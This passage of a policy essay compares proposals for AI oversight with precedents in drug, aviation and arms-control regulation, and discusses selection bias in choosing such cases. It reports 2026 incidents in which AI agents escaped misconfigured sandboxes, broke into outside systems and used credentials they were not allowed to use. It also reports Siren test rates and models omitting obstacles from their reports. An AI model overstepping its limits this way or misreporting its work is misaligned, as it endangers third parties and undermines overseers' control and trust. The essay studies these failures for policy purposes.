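Supporters can answer much of this by moving the checks earlier and adding more of them. Drugs are already tested in stages, first on animals, then on small groups of people, and then in large trials. An AI regulator could require permission before a very large training run, again before staff use the model as an agent on company systems, and again before each wider release. The check on internal use would have caught the July research model if it had required OpenAI to isolate the agents properly and prove that it had.

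Such checks only work if officials can see what happens inside a company. After the summer's incidents, Mackenzie Arnold of the Institute for Law & AI called for greater visibility into companies' internal deployments, according to the institute. Without that visibility, a rule about internal use would depend on developers to report their own breaches. The extra stages would also involve the regulator in ordinary research decisions, where delay does the most harm. Limiting the rule to the largest models would reduce that harm.

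Monitoring after release would catch problems that tests had missed, and a regulator could withdraw its approval if they were serious. Withdrawal is easier for a model that stays on its developer's servers than for a drug, because the developer can switch the model off for everyone within minutes. No one can recall a model whose weights are public, so its approval would in practice be permanent, and a regulator would have to demand stronger evidence before granting it.

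The FDA's record suggests that companies lose interest in testing once they have permission to sell. Carpenter and Ezell cite a study of the drugs the FDA approved in 2008, for which companies had promised 85 further studies. Five years later, the companies had completed 26 of them. An AI regulator could avoid this by granting licences that expire unless the developer supplies the promised evidence.

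### American practice in 2026

On 6 May, Kevin Hassett, director of the White House National Economic Council, told Fox Business that the Trump administration might order a process for releasing models like Anthropic's Mythos once they had been "proven safe — just like an FDA drug" (Fortune, 2026). Anthropic had announced Mythos, which has unusual hacking ability, in April.

The draft order was much weaker than that. *Trump Abandons 'FDA for AI' Proposal* (Görgen, 2026) describes a voluntary scheme that would have given the government access to models for 90 days before launch and expressly ruled out mandatory licensing. The draft assigned classified testing to the National Security Agency. Görgen objects that the FDA is a civilian agency whose rules are open to public comment, whose evaluations anyone can read and whose decisions companies can challenge in court, while secret tests by an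 intelligence agency have none of these features.

President Trump cancelled the signing of the AI safety order on 21 May, saying it "could have been a blocker" to America's lead over China. On 2 June he signed a revised version that cut the review period from 90 days to 30 (Michigan Public, *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models*, 2026). In *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, Olaizola Rosenblat (2026) welcomed the order as the framework of a workable system but regretted that it was not mandatory.

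Ten days later, on 12 June, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. The Brennan Center (2026), a legal research institute, described the measure as a chaotic ban on foreigners using Claude Fable 5, the public version of Mythos 5. Anthropic had to withdraw both models from public use until 1 July. On 26 June, at the government's request, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, but said that such a process should not become the long-term default. The administration cleared the model for general release on 8 July, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*.

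Adam Conner argues in his article for the liberal think tank that these steps together amount to licensing. A company that has seen its competitor's models disappear will not regard a government request as optional. Conner returned to the argument in October in *The Many Open Questions* (2026), published in Lawfare. The administration had still not published the framework that the June order called for, and outsiders did not know which models it covered. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the Foundation for American Innovation, a right-leaning think tank, had reached much the same conclusion in June.

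Conner is right that the government was deciding when companies could release their best models. But this was only half of approval regulation as Carpenter and Ezell define it. The FDA also tells companies in advance what evidence it needs and bases its decision on that evidence. The government had no public rule specifying which tests would satisfy it, so Anthropic and OpenAI could not plan their testing around a known standard, and the public could not judge whether the decisions were sound.

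The legal basis was also weak. As Just Security explained, the president cannot require permits for AI models without authority from Congress, and the June order did not claim any. An essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog found export-control law an awkward substitute, partly because the Trump administration had rescinded a Biden-era rule in May 2025 that would have created a specific control on model weights.

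Conner accepts that a president may sometimes need to restrict a dangerous model, and thinks the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. Conner wants Congress to make the power temporary, require the government to disclose its use, and let companies go to court. These safeguards would partly address the James Madison Institute's objection about political leverage, although a company that needs future approvals may hesitate to sue.

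On 29 September, Trump and several AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. Reuters reported on 3 December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of December. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, so the auditors may start work before they have those standards to check against.

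Auditors who examine how a company runs its tests could notice a problem like the one at OpenAI in July, which a review of finished products would have missed. But the Accord is voluntary, and a company that disliked its auditor's findings could still release the model.

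## Whether fixes were available, and whether AI has them

Auditors may find out why an AI system misbehaved, but they can prevent a repeat only if somebody knows what to change. A fix is fully *available* if it meets four conditions: people know what it is, it works, someone has the power to make others adopt it, and it keeps working as the technology changes. The elixir disaster of 1937 happened because the third condition wasn't met. Checking the medical journals would have prevented it, but no law required anyone to check.

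Fixes also differ in how much they prevent. After the Bedford crash, the NTSB recommended a retrofit to fix one gust lock design and changes to certification that could catch bad designs in other aircraft. A fix for a whole class of failures is worth more, but showing that it works is harder because many of the failures it should prevent have not happened yet.

### The Washington collision

On 29 January 2025 an American Airlines regional jet collided with an Army Black Hawk helicopter near Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport, killing all 67 people aboard. The NTSB (2026) investigated for a year, published over 19,000 pages of evidence, and issued 74 findings and 50 recommendations. According to the Eno Center for Transportation's *NTSB Chair Testifies Before Senate Commerce Committee on DCA Crash Investigation*, the probable cause was that a helicopter route ran too close to a runway,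 overworked controllers lost track of the situation, and the Army had not made its pilots aware of instrument errors.

The best-known recommendation concerns ADS-B. Since 2020 the FAA has required aircraft in most controlled airspace to carry ADS-B Out, which broadcasts their position. It does not require ADS-B In, which receives the broadcasts and can tell pilots where other aircraft are. The NTSB simulated how an alerting system based on ADS-B would have performed that night. The jet's crew would have heard a warning 59 seconds before the collision of traffic straight ahead, below them, three miles away and descending. A second warning, 35 seconds before the collision, would have given the helicopter's distance as two miles.

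Jennifer Homendy, who chairs the NTSB, told the Senate that the accident would not have happened if the jet had carried ADS-B In. She is probably right, since the equipment then in use could warn only that traffic was in the area (Funk, *Bill on NTSB-recommended aircraft locator systems fails in the House*, 2026). However, a simulation can show only when an alert would have sounded, not what the pilots would have done. The receivers also work best if other aircraft broadcast. The helicopter was on a training flight with its ADS-B Out switched off for security reasons, and the system would not have worked anyway, according to *Congress ready to vote on aviation safety reforms* (ABC News, 2026).

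The NTSB had recommended ADS-B In since 2008 and repeated the recommendation after a 2019 midair collision in Alaska, but the FAA never required it. Cost was one obstacle. American Airlines fitted 298 of its Airbus A321s for about $50,000 each, and private pilots can buy a portable receiver for about $400. These sums are small compared with the price of an airliner, but Funk notes that nobody knows the total cost, partly because engineers have not yet designed a system for every type of aircraft.

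The Senate took up the recommendation in December 2025, unanimously passing the ROTOR Act, which would require ADS-B In. OPB's *U.S. House rejects aviation safety bill after Pentagon abruptly withdraws support* (2026) reports that the Pentagon had supported the bill but, the day before the House vote, warned of "unresolved budgetary burdens and operational security risks" without specifying them. On 24 February the House voted 264 to 133 in favour, one vote short of the two-thirds required under its fast-track procedure, according to Khaleej Times' *US House fails to pass aviation safety bill after Pentagon drops support* (2026).

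Airlines, the military and private aviation groups preferred a House bill, the ALERT Act. It dealt with more of the NTSB's recommendations, but as introduced it told the FAA to study which technology would be best before requiring any. The NTSB refused to support it. After the committees revised the bill, the NTSB's *Statement from the National Transportation Safety Board* (2026) accepted that the required actions would address its recommendations once agencies completed them. The victims' families still wanted fixed dates because negotiation and rulemaking create "opportunities for delay that cost lives", according to Funk's *NTSB supports revised House aviation safety bill* (2026). The version the House passed by 396 to 10 on 14 April set a deadline of 31 December 2031, according to DLA Piper's *The ROTOR Act and the ALERT Act* (2026).

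The two chambers took almost eight more months to reconcile their bills, mainly because of the military provisions. On 7 December they announced a final agreement that keeps the 2031 deadline and stops the armed forces from switching off their broadcasts on routine and training flights (Walsh, *Congress Reaches Deal On ROTOR Act, Expanding ADS-B In Requirements*, 2026). The FAA would have a year to propose the rule, and some operators could seek up to two extra years to install built-in equipment (Prokerala, *US lawmakers reach aviation safety deal*, 2026). Congress had not passed the agreement by 8 December, though its leaders hoped to attach it to a year-end package.

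Even if the bill passes, its deadline will fall nearly seven years after the collision and 23 years after the NTSB first recommended ADS-B In. The remedy was known, and there is good evidence that it works, but adoption was slow. The FAA could have required the equipment, but the NTSB could not force it to. The delay has not made the equipment obsolete, because aircraft stay in service for decades and in 2031 pilots will still need to know where other traffic is.

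### Repairs to the sandbox and changes to the model

Developers can respond to an AI incident by changing what a model can access or how it tends to behave. Repairs to containment and permissions resemble ordinary engineering. Agents often run in a *sandbox*, an isolated environment that limits the files, tools and networks they can use. If a sandbox has an open internet connection, an engineer can close the connection and check that it is closed.

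Several of the 2026 incidents had this kind of cause. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models broke into real organisations' systems, one more than the company had first disclosed. In each case, the model was told it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected it to the open internet. The same outside company had built all four tests, which made the fault easier to trace.

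Anthropic could also search its other transcripts for the same failure. Its first search, of roughly 141,000 transcripts, missed the fourth case. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million it flagged. The review found nothing else as serious, though this result depends on Claude recognising misconduct by other Claude models. No airline could check its past flights so thoroughly.

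Britain's AISI, by contrast, had deliberately enabled internet access in the hacking test that went wrong. Claude Mythos 5 took actions outside the test's scope in 9 of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). AISI no longer provides internet access as standard in such tests. This is a sensible fix, but it leaves the model just as likely to act outside its task if it gets another connection.

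Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the incidents to a failure of operational security and to two faults in the models. The first fault is motivated reasoning, in which a model justifies an action it is already inclined to take, and the second is a willingness to cause harm in pursuit of a narrow task. The company improved its containment and monitoring within about a month. Both model faults had persisted even though the company had described them in earlier safety reports.

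A containment repair may also fix only known flaws. OpenAI made repairs in early July before restarting its tests, but agents still attacked Hugging Face within days.

### Measured changes in behaviour

The largest measured improvement of 2026 came in a test that used a deliberately weakened sandbox. Mythos 5, which Anthropic released in June, used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 39 per cent of scenarios. Mythos 5.2, released on 9 November, did so in 3.1 per cent, Help Net Security reported that month.

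These figures probably come from Siren, a test that Anthropic's researchers describe in *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren* (O'Rahilly and Kaviani, 2026). Siren gives an agent a routine task in a sandbox with a known weakness and places something useful outside, such as a password or a file. It has 26 kinds of flawed sandbox and more than 1,700 scenarios, according to a Chinese-language account, *Anthropic 推出 Siren 蜜罐系统* (杨, 2026). The instructions may stress urgency but never authorise the agent to leave. A second, secure sandbox surrounds the weak one to protect real systems.

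Siren distinguishes reaching outside the sandbox, using what is there, and using it without a reasonable belief that this is allowed. Anthropic counts only the last as misaligned. The rate of misaligned use was 25.8 per cent for Mythos 5, 12.7 per cent for Mythos 5.1, and between 0.6 and 1.6 per cent for Mythos 5.2 and the Claude 5.5 models. But the newest models still reached outside the sandbox, or tried to, in 21 to 32 per cent of scenarios.

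Anthropic does not fully know why its models improved. 杨 reports that the researchers think training on examples of respecting boundaries may have helped, along with other factors they have not identified. This makes the improvement harder to rely on than a redesigned valve, because engineers cannot be sure of including a fix in the next product if they do not know what it was.

Instructions had a clearer effect, because the researchers could add them and rerun the same model. They told each agent what kind of sandbox it was in, what it could not access, and that it should stop and report if it lacked permission. Attempts to reach outside the sandbox fell by 68 to 96 per cent. When the researchers also gave agents a way to report weaknesses and added a separate check of each action before it ran, misaligned use fell to zero for five models and to 0.1 per cent for Mythos 5.

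These results are impressive, but Anthropic warns that they do not estimate risk in real use or replace a properly secured sandbox. A score of zero also does not rule out failures. By the formula used earlier for drug trials, 1,700 runs without a failure would still allow a failure rate as high as about 1 in 570, even if the model had not recognised the test.

OpenAI also used instructions to deal with a less dramatic fault. In two tests, its GPT-6.2 models failed more often than GPT-6 Astra to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. According to the company's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026), instructions added to Codex, its coding agent, substantially reduced these omissions. Those instructions apply only within Codex, so a customer who runs the same model with different software would need to add similar ones.

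| Test of availability | ADS-B In | Repair to a sandbox | Change to a model's behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do people know the fix? | Yes, since at least 2008 | Usually, once someone finds the weakness | Partly; Anthropic cannot fully explain its gains |
| Does it work? | Simulated warnings came 59 and 35 seconds before impact | Yes, for that weakness | It greatly lowers failure rates in tests |
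| Can anyone compel adoption? | Yes, the FAA or Congress | Rarely in the United States | Rarely in the United States |
| Does it last? | For decades | Until the software changes or an agent finds another way out | Developers must check every new model |

### Quick updates and quick replacements

An optimist would say that fixes are much easier to adopt in AI than in aviation. Mechanics have to equip aircraft one at a time, whereas a developer can change the instructions in its own products for every user at once. Changing instructions also costs little, so the developer has little reason to resist. Anthropic's models improved on Siren within five months, while Congress spent a year on a bill about equipment that already existed.

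However, this speed applies mainly to hosted models and to changes in behaviour. Copies of a model whose weights are public will not receive an update unless their owners install it. Many customers and outside testers also run agents in their own sandboxes, which the developer cannot reconfigure. Changes to the sandbox are the more dependable kind of repair, but they may therefore spread almost as slowly as new cockpit equipment.

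Pessimists argue that a new model can bring back an old failure. Anthropic released three versions of Mythos between June and November. The September version misused what it found in Siren half as often as its predecessor, but Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for that version calls its results on the company's standard safety tests "mixed" compared with the predecessor's. The same document raised the assessed risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low" because the summer's incidents had made Anthropic less certain. OpenAI's unreported obstacles are a clearer example of a fault that worsened in a newer model.

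Improvement on one measure may also be weak evidence of improvement on another. *Overview*, a summary of the safety report on Mythos Preview, the model Anthropic announced in April, records that destructive actions had fallen from 25 per cent to 0.8 per cent in two generations. Yet Mythos 5, announced two months later, was the model that did so badly on Siren. The tests measure different things, so the earlier gain may have been real, but it did not extend to all kinds of harmful action.

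The summary adds that a more capable model can do more damage when it fails. The fall from 39 to 3.1 per cent is roughly a thirteenfold reduction. If each failure became thirteen times as harmful on average, the expected harm would be unchanged. Nobody has measured harm per failure well enough to know whether this has happened.

On balance, the pessimist is right about individual patches, but a test can outlast the model that prompted it. Anthropic now runs Siren on new Claude models before deployment, so it should notice if the behaviour returns. Anthropic will have to keep adding scenarios to Siren, or developers may end up training models to pass the old ones.

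### Recommendations without a reliable remedy

An investigator who finds a weakness in a sandbox can recommend closing it. If the cause is how a model behaves, the investigator may have no remedy that reliably removes the behaviour. The investigator could still recommend limiting what the model can access, requiring every later model to pass a test, and publishing the results.

A limit on failures has to reflect how many agents are running. In situations as tempting as Siren's, the lowest rate of misusing outside resources among the newest models without added safeguards was 0.6 per cent. If a company ran 10,000 agents in such situations at that rate, it should expect about 60 violations. To expect no more than one, it would need a rate of 1 in 10,000. Showing this with 95 per cent confidence would take about 30,000 runs without a failure, compared with Siren's 1,700 scenarios. An investigator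 could recommend that target without knowing how to reach it, and let the developer choose among better training, more safeguards and fewer agents.

Recommending more research is also reasonable if it comes with a deadline and restrictions in the meantime. The NTSB objected to the first ALERT Act because it would have had the FAA study alternatives to a system already shown to work. Motivated reasoning in AI models has no proven fix, so an investigator would have a much better reason to ask for a study.

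The last option is to stop using the model. This is technically easy if the model is hosted, as Anthropic showed when it withdrew Mythos and Fable in June. How much users lose depends on what they can switch to. At the pace METR measured, a model five months older could handle tasks less than 40 per cent as long. The older model might also be more dangerous. An airline that grounds a new aircraft can usually fall back on an older type with a long safety record, but a customer who went back from Mythos 5.2 to Mythos 5 would be using a version with a much worse record on Siren.

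Stopping one use of a model sacrifices less than withdrawing the model altogether. When AISI paused its riskiest hacking tests, it gave up some of the evidence that governments need about dangerous abilities, but everyone else could keep using the models. OpenAI's research model had no outside customers when the company deactivated it after the July breach. An order to withdraw a model that hospitals or security teams use every day would be much harder to justify, particularly if the investigator could not say what the developer had to fix before bringing it back.

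## How the choice of successful precedents biases the lessons

The NTSB had been recommending ADS-B In for 17 years before the Washington collision but had not persuaded the FAA to require it. A proposal that cites the NTSB only for the accidents it helped to prevent omits cases like this. Choosing cases because they succeeded is called *selection on the outcome*, and it leaves failures with the same features unexamined.

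### What the failures would show

Studying only successful safety institutions can make a disaster seem to help in founding a good one even when it makes no difference. Suppose a researcher studies ten institutions that worked and finds that nine followed a disaster. If ten others failed, and nine of those also followed a disaster, then nine of the 18 institutions that followed a disaster succeeded, as did one of the two that did not. The success rate is 50 per cent either way.

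In the table, the ten successes stay the same and only the failures change.

| Failures that followed a disaster | Success rate after a disaster | Success rate without one |
|---|---|---|
| 3 of 10 | 9 of 12, or 75% | 1 of 8, or 12.5% |
| 9 of 10 | 9 of 18, or 50% | 1 of 2, or 50% |
| 10 of 10 | 9 of 19, or 47% | 1 of 1, or 100% |

A disaster looks very useful in the top row, useless in the middle row and very harmful in the bottom row, although the 100 per cent in the bottom row comes from a single institution. Someone with only the list of successes could not tell which row was true.

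The political scientist Barbara Geddes (1990), in *How the Cases You Choose Affect the Answers You Get*, found an example of this bias in research on economic growth. Scholars had studied Taiwan, South Korea, Singapore, Brazil and Mexico, which grew quickly while their governments kept unions weak, and many concluded that weak unions helped growth. Geddes scored developing countries from 1 to 4 on how tightly they controlled organised labour, then compared the scores with growth between 1960 and 1982. In this wider sample, slow-growing countries repressed labour just as often as fast-growing ones. Control of labour accounted for only about 7 per cent of the variation in growth, and countries with tighter control grew slightly more slowly. She did not claim to have refuted the theory, because her test left out other influences on growth.

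Researchers can select for success without meaning to. When Geddes looked only at East Asia, control of labour seemed to explain 56 per cent of the variation in growth. East Asian economies grew by an average of 5.2 per cent a year, compared with 2.2 per cent in Latin America and 1 per cent in Africa, so choosing the region was almost the same as choosing success. AI proposals that borrow from aviation may have a similar problem. Aviation is very safe and has many overlapping protections, so an institution taken from it will look good whether or not it contributed much to that safety. The American railways' mixed results with confidential reporting are therefore a better guide to how the Aviation Safety Reporting System would perform elsewhere than its own record in aviation.

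King, Keohane and Verba (1994), in *Determining What to Observe*, advise researchers to choose cases with at least some variation in the outcome. They warn that even when some variation remains, selecting cases by outcome can hide a real effect. In their example, each accounting course a business student takes adds about $10,000 to their starting salary. Looking only at graduates who earn $100,000 or more would reduce the estimate to about $5,000. Similarly, comparing only fairly successful accident investigators might underestimate how much subpoena power matters.

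Having few cases makes this worse. Suppose two causes together produce an effect of 35, and the only known case has 3 units of one cause and 5 of the other. Then

35 = 3*a* + 5*b*

where *a* and *b* are the effects of one unit of each cause. The values *a* = 10 and *b* = 1 fit, but so do *a* = 5 and *b* = 4, and so do *a* = −10 and *b* = 13, which would make one of the causes harmful. King and colleagues point out that describing the case in more detail would not settle the matter. AI proposals face the same difficulty, with five institutions and at least six preconditions that might explain their success.

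One suggested remedy is to divide each case into smaller ones. Leaders used the Moscow–Washington hotline in several crises with different results, and researchers could compare those crises. They could also compare the NTSB recommendations that regulators adopted with the ones that regulators ignored.

### Survivorship, hindsight and plain dissimilarity

*Survivorship bias* is one of three other problems that are easy to confuse with selection on the outcome. It occurs when failures disappear before a researcher chooses which cases to study. King and colleagues note that European scholars underestimated early African art because much of it was wooden and had decayed. They also cite the historian Charles Tilly, who noted that Europe had about 500 more or less independent political units in 1500 and about 25 in 1900. A history of state formation that covers only France, Spain and England leaves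 out nearly all the units that existed in 1500.

Ansari borrows from monitoring systems that are all still running. Studying them is a sensible way to find procedures that work, but a government cannot learn from them how often such systems fail. A list of institutions working in 2026 would similarly omit the Cyber Safety Review Board, which lasted less than three years.

The year in which a study ends can have a similar effect. Geddes describes an essay by the economist Albert Hirschman on Chilean inflation, which covered events up to 1961. Inflation was 33 per cent in 1959, 5 per cent in 1960 and 10 per cent in 1961. Hirschman suggested that competing groups would eventually see that the struggle driving up prices was futile. But inflation rose again, and Chile had hyperinflation from 1973 to 1976. Likewise, someone who judged nuclear inspections in Iran in 2016, when the nuclear agreement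 took effect, would have had good reason to call them a success, but by November 2026 inspectors still could not account for Iran's highly enriched uranium.

*Hindsight bias* makes an outcome seem easier to foresee than it was. In 1976, with the 1918 influenza pandemic in mind, American health officials began a mass vaccination campaign against swine flu, but the expected pandemic never came, according to *The Swine Flu Episode and the Fog of Epidemics* (2006). Officials had to decide before they knew what the virus would do, but the campaign now looks like an obvious mistake. Hindsight can also make a decision look better. Frances Kelsey's delay of thalidomide looks far-sighted because the drug turned out to cause birth defects, although the FDA's concern at the time was nerve damage in adults.

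Dissimilarity between a precedent and AI is a separate problem from biased selection, because better sampling cannot solve it. A researcher could examine every nuclear agreement ever made, including the failures, and still need evidence about AI chips to know whether they resemble plutonium in the ways that matter. Even if the resemblance were perfect, the precedent would not support similar inspections for AI if inspections had done little to prevent the spread of nuclear weapons.

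### What successes alone can test

The rule against studying only successes has an exception for claims that a condition is *necessary*. A single success without the condition refutes such a claim. Levy explains in *Case Studies* that only cases in which the outcome occurred can do this, so it makes sense to study only those. Testing a claim that a condition is *sufficient*, meaning that it always brings success, requires looking for failures in which the condition was present.

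Gisselquist (2014) gives an example from the political scientist Douglas Dion in *Paired Comparison and Theory Development*. To test whether revolutions require a crisis of the state, a researcher should list all social revolutions, draw a random sample and check whether a crisis came before each one. A list of state crises would be useless for this purpose. Gisselquist thinks Geddes takes too narrow a view of how theories develop, and Seawright says in *Beyond Mill* that other scholars have also disputed the early criticisms by Geddes and by King and colleagues. Levy adds that many researchers do not apply the rule to *process tracing*, which follows the chain of events within one case instead of comparing several. Cavers used this kind of evidence when he traced the 1938 safety filing to the elixir deaths.

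A condition that passes the test may still be unimportant. Suppose 90 per cent of all safety institutions, good and bad, have a written charter. The chance that five successful ones picked at random would all have a charter is 0.9⁵, or about 59 per cent. Finding a charter in all five would therefore be weak evidence that charters contribute to success.

The test is more useful for the conditions that AI proposals inherit, because some of the originals succeeded, at least partly, without them.

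| Claim | Possible counterexample | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Investigators must explain every link in the cause | TWA Flight 800, where the NTSB found a probable cause without knowing for certain what ignited the vapour | Too strong |
| Investigators must be able to compel evidence | The Cyber Safety Review Board's review of Microsoft | Too strong for a cooperative company |
| Tests before sale must predict the harm | Thalidomide in the United States | Too strong |
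| A leader at the other end of a hotline must reply | Brezhnev's silence over Poland in 1980, after which Soviet troops stayed out | Unclear, because Carter also gave the warning publicly |
| International inspectors need a material they can track | None among the five originals | Not refuted, but barely tested |

Animal tests of thalidomide missed the birth defects, but the FDA's delay was enough to keep the drug off the American market because doctors in other countries discovered the harm in patients already taking it. Poor tests are therefore not a decisive objection to licensing AI. But an American regulator that held back a new model could learn from its use elsewhere only if somebody was already using that model or a similar one. Waiting would reveal much less about a frontier model that exists only on its developer's computers.

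The IAEA is the only international inspectorate among the five precedents, so its dependence on fissile material does not establish that every inspectorate needs a similarly trackable material. A good way to test that claim would be to list successful arms inspections and look for any that worked without a scarce material.

### Whether a crisis is needed

Before the July breach, some AI security experts thought only a "Three Mile Island for AI" would make governments act. The history of the five original cases gives limited support to the idea that such an event is necessary.

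| Institution or rule | Crisis | Part the crisis played |
|---|---|---|
| NTSB, 1967 | None in particular | Little; the board came with a new government department |
| ASRS, 1976 | Crash of TWA Flight 514, 1974 | Prompted the scheme |
| Hotline, 1963 | Cuban missile crisis, 1962 | Gave new urgency to an idea that had failed in 1958 |
| IAEA, 1957 | Bombing of Hiroshima, 1945 | Made the danger plain, but the agency opened 12 years later |
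| Drug safety filing, 1938 | Elixir sulfanilamide, 1937 | Added the filing rule to a reform already before Congress |
| Drug approval, 1962 | Thalidomide, 1961 | Helped to pass a bill that had begun as an attempt to cut prices |

Only the ASRS and the 1938 filing rule look like direct products of a disaster. More often, a crisis helped people who already had a plan, and the plan did not always address what had gone wrong. The NTSB was created without a founding disaster, so a safety institution does not always need one. AI may still need one, however, because the dangers of air travel were already familiar in 1967.

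Some crises also produce no strong institution. After the SolarWinds hack, the US government created a review board that never reviewed SolarWinds and could not compel anyone to cooperate. Covid-19 killed millions of people, but no international investigator can force a government to hand over evidence about where a pandemic began. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a Soviet military laboratory at Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people, and the world still has no inspectorate for biological weapons. A disaster is therefore not sufficient to produce a strong institution either, which a count of only the disasters behind famous institutions would not show.

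### A weapons ban without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention, opened for signature in 1972, is a useful comparison with the IAEA. It bans an entire class of weapons but has no body that routinely checks compliance. A government that suspects a violation can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. The Soviet government blamed the 1979 anthrax deaths in Sverdlovsk on tainted meat, and the treaty gave no inspectors the right to investigate. Defectors eventually exposed the secret Soviet biological weapons programme.

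Governments spent years negotiating an inspection system for the Biological Weapons Convention. The United States rejected the draft in 2001, arguing that it would not catch cheats and could expose commercial and defence secrets. AI companies and their governments would probably raise similar objections. Unlike plutonium, a pathogen can grow from a small sample into a large stock, much as a thief can copy a model's weights any number of times.

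Nuclear safeguards have a better record than the Biological Weapons Convention, but inspectors may not be the reason. The biological ban applied to the Soviet Union, while the nuclear treaty let it keep its bombs and so gave it far less reason to cheat. Pathogens are also harder to track than nuclear material. Comparing the treaties cannot separate the effect of inspectors from the effects of these differences. The convention is still a serious warning against signing an AI agreement first and leaving verification until later.

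### Which precedents AI authors study

Hatz sorts the 43 works in her review into four groups: the early control of nuclear technology, strategy between rival states, international institutions and domestic safety rules. She searched for works that used nuclear history to draw lessons for AI, so her sample cannot show how often writers prefer nuclear precedents to others. But she considers nuclear models dominant in proposals about catastrophic risk and international security, citing a 2023 review of proposed AI institutions by Matthijs Maas and José Jaime Villalobos. The EU's AI Act, by contrast, draws on product safety law.

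Hatz also left out works that made no explicit recommendations for AI. This was reasonable for a review of policy lessons, but it could exclude work by a historian who studied the nuclear record and found no lessons in it.

The literature does contain failures. Besides the Baruch Plan, Hatz describes Katja Grace's study of the physicist Leó Szilárd, who tried to persuade other physicists to keep fission research secret before the atomic bomb existed. Grace found that he had limited or ambiguous success at best. Toby Ord examined how Soviet spies got past the Manhattan Project's security. Jeffrey Ding compared American attempts to cooperate on nuclear safety with the Soviet Union, Russia and China, including some that failed, and found that the complexity of the technology and trust between governments both mattered. Ding's approach is the most useful of these for predicting whether cooperation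 on AI safety would work, because his cases have different outcomes.

The works on domestic safety rules are more exposed to selection on the outcome, which means choosing precedents because they succeeded. Hatz calls these works "quite optimistic", and their message is that AI regulation can build on proven frameworks from industries such as nuclear power and aviation. If a study includes a framework because it is proven, a regulator cannot learn from the study which of the framework's features made it succeed. Hatz cites a 2024 RAND study of historical analogues by Michael Vermeer among the works that caution against overstating such conclusions.

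Wasil, by contrast, examines how inspectorates responded to suspected violations in Iran, Syria and Russia. In the bleakest case, the United States determined in 2024 that Russian forces had used chemical weapons in Ukraine, but the international inspectorate for chemical weapons opened no official investigation. These cases are good evidence of what happens when a powerful country obstructs enforcement.

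Cases chosen because a violation occurred are poor evidence of how often inspections work, because this is also selection on the outcome. A country that decided not to cheat because it expected inspectors to catch it leaves no scandal to study. King and colleagues make the same criticism of research on military threats that looked only at acute crises and so left out threats that had worked earlier. Wasil partly allows for this, noting that agreements often have decades of relatively strong compliance between periods of friction.

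### How officials choose their analogies

Governments tend to choose precedents less carefully than scholars do. In *Afghanistanization*, Hornstein (2021) uses the work of the political scientist Yuen Foong Khong to explain why the Obama administration compared Afghanistan with Vietnam. In Khong's account, decision makers often pick an analogy "on the basis of superficial similarities" and favour cases that come easily to mind.

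In *Parallels, prescience and the past*, Mumford (2015) cites the political scientist Robert Jervis, who argues that politicians also draw on their own experience, on events that marked their generation and on the last war their country fought. Mumford adds that they draw on events almost everyone knows, such as the appeasement of Hitler at Munich. During the Suez crisis of 1956, British Prime Minister Anthony Eden compared Egypt's President Nasser with Hitler in a letter urging President Eisenhower to support military action.

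Eden's letter could have been an honest attempt to learn from the 1930s, or to win an argument, or both. Brändström, Bynander and ’t Hart (2004) distinguish these two uses of the past. They cite Richard Neustadt and Ernest May for the view that policymakers try to learn from history, even if they do it badly. Other scholars think policymakers use history opportunistically. Mumford believes the opportunistic use has grown since the attacks of 11 September 2001.

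This matters for AI because plane crashes and Hiroshima come easily to mind. Few legislators will remember that the freight railways in the first trial of confidential reporting had left by the end of the study, although that bears more directly on whether the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) can move to a new field. Writers can also choose precedents to support a conclusion they have already reached. One who wants strict control can cite the FDA, one who prefers self-regulation can cite the brokers' own regulator, and neither has to explain the other's example.

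Neustadt and May's 1986 guide for decision makers, *Thinking in Time*, offered a better way to use the past. An article on the History News Network places them in a school of thought that values history most when it overturns conventional wisdom. On this view, an official who likes the idea of an AI inspectorate would read about the Biological Weapons Convention before reading about the IAEA.

### The case for imperfect analogies

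Hatz would object that much of this criticism assumes people use nuclear history only to predict what will work. She argues that the analogy also supplies concepts, warnings and bold options, and that none of these requires AI to closely resemble nuclear weapons.

Concepts are the easiest part of a precedent to apply to AI. Dan Hendrycks and colleagues adapted the nuclear idea of mutual assured destruction into "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", in which each great power holds back from seeking dominance through superintelligence because rivals could attack its AI infrastructure. Eoghan Stafford and colleagues combined a model of nuclear arms races with one of patent races. In their model, investing in safety can sometimes increase risk, because it encourages competitors to deploy less mature systems sooner. This result can be useful even to readers who don't think AI resembles a nuclear weapon,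 and they can check it by examining the model's assumptions.

Precedents used to argue for considering bold options need even less similarity to AI. One failed example, such as the Baruch Plan, is enough to show that a radical proposal can be taken seriously. Hatz cites work by Waqar Zaidi and Allan Dafoe, who argue that the shock of the atomic bomb briefly gave respectability to ideas that would normally have seemed naive. Choosing precedents by their outcome does not bias this argument, because it claims only that something happened once.

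When a precedent serves as a warning, its differences from AI can be the lesson. If nuclear inspectors rely on radiation and chips emit none, AI inspectors need another way to find chips. Ord's history of wartime spying describes leaks even from the Los Alamos laboratory, so AI developers should not put off safety research until just before they build a very powerful system, expecting secrecy to give them time. Hatz also observes that policymakers will keep invoking nuclear history whatever scholars do, so it is better for someone to examine it critically.

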